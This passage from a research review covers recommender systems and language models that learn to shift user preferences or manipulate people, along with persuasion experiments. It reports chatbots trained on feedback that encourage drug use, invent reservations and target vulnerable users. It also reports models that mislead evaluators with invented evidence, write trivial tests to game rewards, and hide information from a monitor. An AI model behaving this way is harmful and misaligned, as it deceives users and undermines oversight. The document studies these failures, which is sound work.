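The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one and concentrated users in one small region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, what they chose there had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly, so the 31 per cent is the gain over a recommender that influences people as a side effect, not over one that only serves them.

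The penalty depends on how much better the chosen items look to the user now than they would have looked to the same user with other preferences. A large difference suggests that the recommender created the tastes it was satisfying. Carroll and colleagues subtract this difference for both the initial and the random-feed preferences. Rearranged, the objective is a weighted sum of the three scores in the table, with equal weights. It combines the real-time, initial and natural shifts rewards from the second section, in the hope that one makes up for the faults of another.

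The penalty worked well in the simulation, where it raised the long-horizon recommender's total across the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. But engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below that of the unpenalized myopic recommender. A platform that cares only about engagement would therefore get more of it by shortening the horizon than by adding the penalty. The penalized myopic recommender could get more engagement than the unpenalized one because neither was optimized for total engagement over the session.

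Real platforms don't know how their users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten choices long, and used it as a stand-in for the users. A long-horizon recommender trained on this stand-in, without the penalty, got only 6.40 in engagement from the original simulated users. Errors in the stand-in had removed about 60 per cent of the recommender's advantage over the myopic one. But these errors didn't protect the users. Measured by their initial preferences, the recommender scored −1.24, worse than the −0.08 of the one trained directly on the simulated users.

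The stand-in also gave scores that were too high, rating the directly trained, unpenalized recommender at 1.28 by initial preferences when the correct figure was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, and a recommender trained on it with the penalty did nearly as well as one trained on the users themselves. All of this requires knowing how preferences translate into choices, because a platform observes only the choices.

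### What the simulated users are like

The three simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms learn to influence people when the designers have made influence possible and set up the simulation so that it increases the algorithms' reward. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. How often real feeds create such conditions depends on how real people change, and the simulations make very different assumptions about this. In one, opposing posts strengthen political loyalties. In another, seeing a topic always increases interest in it. In the third, people adopt whatever tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

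In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticize this way of choosing assumptions. They object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether the theory of chosen preferences applies to recommenders. They also reject models in which interest in a topic can grow without limit. They propose starting from effects that psychologists have established, then checking whether the resulting behaviour is plausible. They have not fitted their own models to data from a platform.

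Two of the effects have simple formulas. *Mere exposure* means that people come to like what they often see, so each recommendation moves a preference p a fraction m of the way towards the item v:

p → p + m(v − p).

*Hedonic adaptation* means that feelings return to a baseline b. It adds h(b − p) at each step, whatever the recommender shows. If the recommender repeats one item, the preference settles at

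(mv + hb) / (m + h).

With the values Curmei and colleagues use for exposure (m = 0.1) and adaptation (h = 0.01), the preference settles 91 per cent of the way from the baseline to the item. If the two were equally strong, it would settle halfway. Once exposure ends, adaptation undoes half the change in 69 steps. As with Bob's conspiracy theories, the recommender may not have to give anything up to keep the change going.

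Curmei and colleagues used mere exposure to compare two recommenders. The first picks items at random but favours those that match the user's tastes. If tastes are fixed, no other method offers more variety for the same engagement. The second considers only items in the direction the user's estimated tastes last moved, which keeps those tastes moving. The second recommender did worse when tastes were fixed, but it achieved more engagement and more variety than the first at an exposure rate of 0.1. A company that tracked these two measures would prefer the second recommender, and could not tell from them that it was designed to shift users' tastes. The comparison covers only exposure rates of 0 and 0.1, so it does not show how malleable tastes must be for the second recommender to do better.

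A third effect, *operant conditioning*, can make influence fail. People turn towards things that are better than they expected and away from things that disappoint them. A recommender that always shows the user's favourite item strengthens that taste at first, but expectations rise too. Eventually a slightly disappointing item weakens the taste, which makes the next one more disappointing, until the user loses all interest. Later the cycle starts again with something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so they treat them as a prediction to test, and possibly as a sign that their formula is wrong.

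Users' preferences can shift a lot even when the algorithm has no incentive to shift them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a common type of recommender that learns from each response and assumes that tastes never change. In the paper's model, users' tastes move towards whatever the system recommends. The more the recommender relies on its current best guess instead of experimenting, the more it can polarize its users. Polarized users are therefore weak evidence that a system has learned to polarize them. Testing for that requires a comparison like those in the three simulations, between learners with and without selection, users who can and cannot change, or short and long horizons.

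### When influence stops paying

Control theory, the mathematics of steering changing systems, can show more exactly when a recommender gains from influencing users. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) summarizes an early one-user model of this kind. In that model, recommendations made the user's opinions more extreme, and extreme opinions increased engagement, so each reinforced the other.

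*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale et al., 2024) leaves out the second half of this loop. In its model, engagement depends only on how close a recommendation is to people's opinions, and extreme opinions do not increase it further. Users influence one another but also hold on to their initial opinions to varying degrees. The recommender shows everyone the same item.

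They compared a myopic recommender, which always recommends the average opinion, with one that plans 50 steps ahead and knows exactly how opinions will change. In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, planning always did better, but only marginally. The two recommenders also changed opinions by similar amounts. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average change was only 0.5 per cent, but the largest change for any one user was 92.5 per cent with planning and 91.6 per cent without. Nearly all of the influence was a side effect of matching the average opinion.

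Planning had a much larger advantage in a network of six users that included one radical, who never changed their mind and whom the others ignored. The planning recommender's steady-state loss, which measures the mismatch between recommendations and opinions, was 57 per cent lower than the myopic recommender's. The planning recommender also moved opinions 24.9 per cent further on average. Because the radical would not move, it recommended items close to the radical's view until the others had shifted towards that view. A single item then suited everyone better. Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real recommender could achieve this gain, because it would need to know how stubborn each person is.

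In this model, the system has an incentive to change users' opinions only because it must show everyone the same thing. If it could give each user a separate recommendation, it would get maximum engagement by matching each person's current opinion and would gain nothing by changing it. Personalization makes individuals easier to influence, but it removes this reason to influence them. Even with personalization, an incentive remains when some opinions are more profitable than others, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

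Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a recommender that does profit from extreme opinions but also pays penalties for them. Their model covers many users and topics, but one user and one topic are enough to show how it works. Let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and u the position that the recommender shows. The recommender tries to minimize

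qx² + ru² − wxu,

where w is the weight on engagement, q the penalty for opinions far from neutral and r the cost of showing strong positions. The engagement term is largest when opinion and recommendation are both extreme and on the same side. The expression equals

r(u − wx/2r)² + (q − w²/4r)x²,

so if q is greater than w²/4r, any departure from neutral makes the total worse. This is Mariano and Frasca's condition for a well-behaved recommender. Because w is squared, a company that doubles the weight on engagement needs four times the penalty. If the condition fails, opinions may grow more extreme without limit, or there may be no best policy at all.

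Failing the condition does not always make influence profitable, because people resist. In the model, opinions move towards the recommendation and are also pulled back to the user's inner belief with strength a. If that belief is neutral, holding the opinion at x requires showing the more extreme position (1 + a)x. Substituting this for u shows that keeping the user away from neutral pays only when

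w > q/(1 + a) + r(1 + a).

With q and r both equal to 1, w must exceed 2.5 for a user with a = 1 and 4.25 for a user with a = 3. Mariano and Frasca's condition that w be below 2 is safe no matter how weakly the user holds the belief. A designer who doesn't know how malleable people are would need that stricter limit.

In a second paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca add a penalty c(u − x)² for showing people positions far from the ones they hold. With q = r = 1 and w = 3, no value of c satisfies their general condition. For a user with a = 1, however, holding the opinion at x = 1 gives the system a net gain of 1 before the penalty, which reduces that gain by c. Influencing this user therefore no longer benefits the system once c exceeds 1. For a user with a = 0.5, whose opinion is easier to hold in place, c has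 to exceed 5.

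## Language models trained on human or simulated approval

The simulated recommenders could influence users only by choosing which items to show them. A language model writes its own messages, so it can also flatter people, leave out bad news or invent evidence. Several groups have trained language models on approval to see whether they learn to do these things. In some experiments other language models played the users, and in two of the studies real people judged what the trained models wrote.

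### Learning from thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chatbot companies collect real ratings of this kind for free and have a commercial reason to use them.

The researchers set up four kinds of conversation. In *therapy-talk*, someone with a problem such as gambling or anger writes to a therapy chatbot. In *booking-assistance*, someone asks for a reservation, but the booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error message. In *action-advice*, someone wonders whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes or skipping medication, then decides and reports back. In *political-questions*, someone asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own. Another language model wrote about 128,000 different openings,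 and each conversation lasted one or two turns.

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In most conversations, the same model also played the user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which makes answers like the good examples more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it does not need two answers to the same question. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

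Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The chatbot encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit. It helped a pharmacist with a gambling problem plan to steal medicines from work. When asked to help with bookings, it announced reservations that did not exist or suggested that the user might not want to go after all. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter. It also praised Stalin to a user who had hinted that political violence is sometimes necessary.

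This outcome was not guaranteed, even though the simulated users rewarded it, because the method finds better-rated answers only by random sampling, and the original chatbot hardly ever produced harmful ones. Williams and colleagues infer that small differences between acceptable answers were enough to guide the optimizer toward harmful ones.

The four settings test different things. The therapy-talk users already want encouragement, so the chatbot can give them what they want at that moment without changing them, although many have said that they are trying to stop. In booking-assistance, the chatbot changes what the user believes, and the user rates it immediately. Only action-advice rewards a two-step plan, because a user who takes the risk has a good experience and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They avoid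 "tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as changes in their values, which fit these examples less well.

### Two users in a hundred

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some of the users vulnerable. These users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged their harmful plans, while the others gave high ratings to answers that discouraged such plans. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes on vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice.

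Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and treated the rest about as well as before. The researchers showed one such chatbot two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The two versions differed only in the character traits listed in the notes. The chatbot helped the independent owner look for the causes of his anger and told the gullible one to shout more often.

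In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the notes did not mention gullibility. The only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot still learned to target vulnerable users, and did so even faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, vulnerable and other users sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the rest.

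The amount of harm to vulnerable users barely depended on their share of the population. The researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users in the training data matters more than their share, much as a model can learn about Paris from a tiny fraction of its text. Testing this directly would require varying one while holding the other constant. If the researchers are right, the risk is greatest on large platforms. With ten million rated conversations, a vulnerable group of 0.1 per cent would still supply 10,000 examples.

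Ordinary safety tests largely missed the targeting. On one standard test of sycophancy, where higher scores are worse, the chatbot scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Even when every user in training was vulnerable, it scored only 0.21. The test questions did not resemble the conversations in which the chatbot had learned to misbehave, and they contained none of the cues that identified vulnerable users.

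Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A chatbot's memory removes that protection for users by supplying details that distinguish one from another.

### Users written to be vulnerable

One objection is that the researchers built the result into their users. The instructions for a vulnerable user with a spending problem stated that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Carroll explained in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that the team decided which character traits made a user vulnerable. The booking tool that always fails and the risky actions that turn out well are also unrealistic.

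Williams and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments with real users. They also argue that a small minority of users is enough for it to emerge, and that some real users probably do give such feedback. People like validation, and they often rate an answer before its consequences appear. Some users may not see what a chatbot did, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

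The reply is convincing for booking-assistance, where anyone who cannot see the error might believe the chatbot. It is weaker for therapy-talk, because the simulated vulnerable users rewarded encouragement consistently, and in the main experiment their notes always identified them as vulnerable. A real person with a gambling problem might thank the chatbot for honest advice one day and resent it the next, and would probably rate few conversations. Such inconsistent, sparse feedback would slow learning but not remove the incentive, as with flattery in the fourth section.

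### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it lowered the chatbot's sycophancy score to 0.06, less than half its score before any of this training. A developer who relied on the sycophancy test would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

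They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none worked reliably, and they failed in two ways.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still became harmful after training only on borderline cases that passed the filter. Apparently, if mild encouragement always gets a better rating than none, a model can learn that more encouragement is better and go well beyond anything in its training data. Removing every harmful example may therefore not prevent harmful behavior.

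In booking-assistance, the filter received the hidden errors and explicit instructions to treat hiding them as deception, and it stopped the chatbot from inventing reservations. The chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass but was unsure about subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. This is harder to recognize as manipulation, and the user is less likely to find out. Carroll compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, because they remove one behaviour while the feedback still rewards others like it.

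The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. The researchers asked it to reason in writing before answering, which it had never done in training. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for them. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The chatbot recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so these results do not show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, but they do suggest that a monitor searching for admissions of manipulation would miss most of the harm.

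### Real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on approval mislead real people. The tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could measure separately how often a model was right and how often people thought it was.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one based on human judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a model's code earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests. The reward agreed with human judgments almost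 as well as two people agreed with each other.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, with ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

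| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, the evaluators were right less often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless. Depending on the task and reward, between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more errors after training, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

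The reading models had learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the version written before training passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

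Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The models trained on imperfect judgments could therefore have earned more approval by serving people better, but their training made them more convincing instead.

The model didn't need to plan ahead, since each answer received its own reward, or to change the evaluators' tastes. The experiment measured false beliefs about single answers under time pressure, but not whether those beliefs lasted. People with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors. The programming reward was an artificial stand-in for human approval, although real people then made the mistakes it had encouraged.

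### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win customers, voters and social media users. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, wrote pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and posts about real news stories. For each task, 20 simulated people with different personalities each chose between two messages, and the models trained on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

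The table shows results for the second version. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's. The last two columns give the share of messages that another language model judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against original | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
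| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but from a low level. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. In their summary, they also pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different versions of the training.

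The absolute rates also limit how much of the success could have come from deception. Llama's sales pitches gained 5.9 percentage points in win rate, while misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. Even if each additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, deception would explain about a twentieth of the gain. In Qwen's social media posts, it could explain up to two-fifths. Llama's posts became both more popular and less deceptive. Most of the gains therefore came from something else, unless the judge missed many subtler exaggerations.

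Some of the success carried over to people. When participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the pitch from the trained model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same rate as in the simulation. This check covered one model on one task and does not show whether deceptive pitches were the ones that persuaded people.

These results seem to conflict with the theory that competition weakens a platform's power to steer people. In that theory, people know what each platform offers and switch when another offers something better. El and Zou's simulated customers see only the pitches and cannot inspect the product. If they can't tell true claims from false ones, they will reward the more attractive pitch whether or not it is true. Competition can then reward all sellers for exaggerating, even while it leaves each of them with little power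 to steer people.

The experiment does not measure how much competition contributed, because every model had a rival whenever it faced an audience. Ordinary preference training also rewards the better-liked of two answers, whether or not the company has competitors.

### Training one step at a time

Most of the influence in these experiments paid off within a single answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied what happens when it takes more than one step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. In MONA, the reward for an action is

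rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, for example by giving them all the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. With MONA, the model's reward for writing tests did not depend on whether its code later passed them. The model scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did much better on independent tests.

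In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to approve them. Nationality affected which simulated loans did well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the rewrite, where a monitor did not notice it, and to use it in the decision. MONA also prevented this.

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal influence diagrams from the second section to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current step and its rewards, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later step. The overseer must estimate an action's later effects instead of waiting to see them, because the incentive for multi-step schemes can return if approval depends on actual outcomes.

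None of these tasks involved persuading people, but the theorem suggests how MONA would affect the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. In action-advice, it would remove the reward that comes from a user's good mood after taking a risk. It would change little in therapy-talk, where the rating follows the first answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot stop sycophancy in single answers, and that a model still has an incentive to make the overseer overestimate how good its actions are. Because the method also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize, they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

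Williams and colleagues made the opposite change, training chatbots over as many as ten turns. This did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two turns, but the longer training was unstable, which the researchers attribute to their optimizer. The incentive may have been present without the learner pursuing it, a distinction Krueger and colleagues make. None of these experiments let a chatbot earn more reward by changing someone gradually over weeks of conversation, the kind of influence for which the break-even horizon matters most.

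### Manipulation depends on the task

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found little evidence that a developer can measure how manipulative a model is once and rely on the result everywhere. They ran six leading models, without further training, through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, a model sold a product and answered a buyer's factual questions. In another, it argued for a false claim in front of jurors.

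The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings when their instructions permitted it. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation between two settings of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise, and unrelated rankings would typically produce values as far from zero as 0.45 in either direction. But if one strong trait explained the manipulation in all five settings, most of the ten correlations should have been clearly positive, and four were negative.

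Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the rewards and the difficulty, meaning how much a model needed to manipulate to succeed. Difficulty mattered most when models could misrepresent facts. In the sales task, product quality affected the rate of misleading answers more than three times as much as the instructions did, and the reward mattered even less. A seller can describe a good product accurately and still succeed, but loses the sale by answering honestly about a defective one.

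Instructions and rewards mattered most when models could misrepresent what they would do or take manipulative actions. The researchers predicted the same for a sixth setting, where models sorted email under pressure to bury messages on certain topics, and all six models behaved as predicted. The difference between these tasks and the others was large but not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the small number of tasks.

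Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one kind of conversation often appeared in others. Training can therefore spread a behaviour across tasks within one model, even if no general trait explains the differences between models. A good result in a sales test is still weak evidence about how the same model would treat a lonely person asking for advice.

### Stronger models

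A stronger model could be better at influencing people, or it could serve them so well that it has less to gain from influence. A simple calculation shows how both could happen. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability a, and evaluators accept a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Its approval rate is

at + (1 − a)f.

Raising accuracy by one percentage point increases approval by t − f points. Making wrong answers convincing enough to raise f by one point increases approval by 1 − a points.

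If a model answers half of its questions correctly (a = 0.5), and evaluators approve 80 per cent of its correct answers (t = 0.8) and 40 per cent of its wrong ones (f = 0.4), a one-point rise in accuracy increases approval by 0.4 points. A one-point rise in f, which comes from making wrong answers more persuasive, increases it by 0.5. If the model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, the gain from accuracy is still 0.4, but the gain from persuasiveness falls to 0.1 because there are few wrong answers left. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the incentive to mislead people. But if training has already raised f to 0.7, the gain from accuracy is also only 0.1, because evaluators accept most wrong answers anyway. Training therefore rewards accuracy less if the model becomes persuasive first. People also tend to give stronger models harder questions, which keeps a from rising and makes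 errors harder to spot.

The training experiments hardly test this, because in most of them the model has no better way to serve the user. Even a highly skilled model cannot make a booking with a tool that always fails, and a therapy-talk user who rewards only encouragement will not reward better advice. In an earlier version of their paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeated their training on three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased in all three, so the problem is not limited to one small model. But the researchers had tuned this training less carefully, so comparisons between the sizes are unreliable. They expect more powerful optimizers to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this, and all of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

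One of Zaman and colleagues' tasks comes closer to testing whether more capable models follow an incentive whether it favors exploitation or honesty. Two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them, so exaggerating brought a larger share. The researchers then added a penalty for lying, which at its highest level always exceeded what a lie could gain. As the penalty rose, lying fell at least seven times as steeply in the five models trained in step-by-step reasoning as in Llama, the only model without that training. More capable models may therefore exploit people more when doing so benefits them and less when it doesn't, although the comparison is weak evidence because it includes only one model without reasoning training.

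## How far persuasion moves beliefs and attitudes

Persuasion experiments measure how much a message changes people's views and how long the change lasts. Researchers typically ask people how much they agree with a statement, then have some talk with a chatbot that argues for or against it and others with one that discusses a harmless topic. Afterward, they ask everyone again.

### Two results from 2026

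*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, the conversations were about British policies and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

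| Persuader | Shift relative to control, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from canvassers.

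In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against 1,422 voters' views on universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone). Another 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view. The remaining 1,106 had no such conversation.

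The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On the question of paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert argument changed the share of supporters by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation by 21. The confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this question alone the effect could be zero.

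The two studies found similar effects from open conversations. The 13 points in the first study are an average movement along a scale, and by the same measure, the open conversation about basic income moved people by about 12 points out of 100. The 21-point figure is a measure of how many people moved into or out of support. It is unclear why covert argument was ten times weaker than open conversation.

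### Why covert argument achieved so little

One reason is that many people never encountered the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, and a survey experiment guarantees that people receive it. In ordinary use, the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten people never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to create openings. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people the chatbot argued with, twice the overall figure.

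Timing may explain another factor of two. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people had read the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimate is 0.14. This comparison is less reliable because people's use of the chatbot determined who was in the group.

That leaves a factor of about 2.5, which probably reflects how intense the persuasion was in each conversation. The covert chatbot was supposed to add only one or two sentences in passing. In a typical conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Adding more brief mentions did not seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third,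 but their opinions moved no further.

Secrecy itself may limit persuasion less than the restraint it requires. In a pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The hidden slant moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The pilot's topic and comparison differ from the main experiment's, but the result suggests that covert persuasion can work fairly well once people are discussing the relevant subject.

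A chatbot that argued more often or more forcefully would be easier to notice. Even the restrained version made people rate the platform as more biased, and they were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, although the number of messages they sent did not fall detectably. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) also found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a chatbot was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased.

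Training on approval might therefore favour subtle persuasion over the blatant kind. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and generated a second reply to each under the open instructions. A public reward model scored the covert reply higher in 67 per cent of pairs. When the open reply left out basic income, the scores did not differ, which suggests that a brief mention does little to reduce approval.

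The donation result also differs in its outcome. Straight after the conversation, participants decided what to do with a small sum they had just received. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points in experiments with 14,779 people. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a large shift in opinion does not imply a large change in behaviour. The canvassers also had to work by text and might have done better face to face.

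### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of this question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to use stories, moral appeals or other techniques. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

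The number of claims also seems to explain why AI beat the debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

These claims were often wrong. In the 2025 study, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Participants hardly noticed the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied.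 Feedback from such people would do little to discourage false claims. The evaluators in the previous section similarly approved of wrong answers that models had learned to defend.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested optimizing a system to change beliefs. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the best-of-N method from the fourth section. This added 2.3 points of persuasion for openly available models and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

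Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the same method, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Choosing among a dozen replies is mild optimization, so these figures do not measure how much a model could gain from reinforcement learning that rewards it for changing beliefs.

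### The campaign baseline

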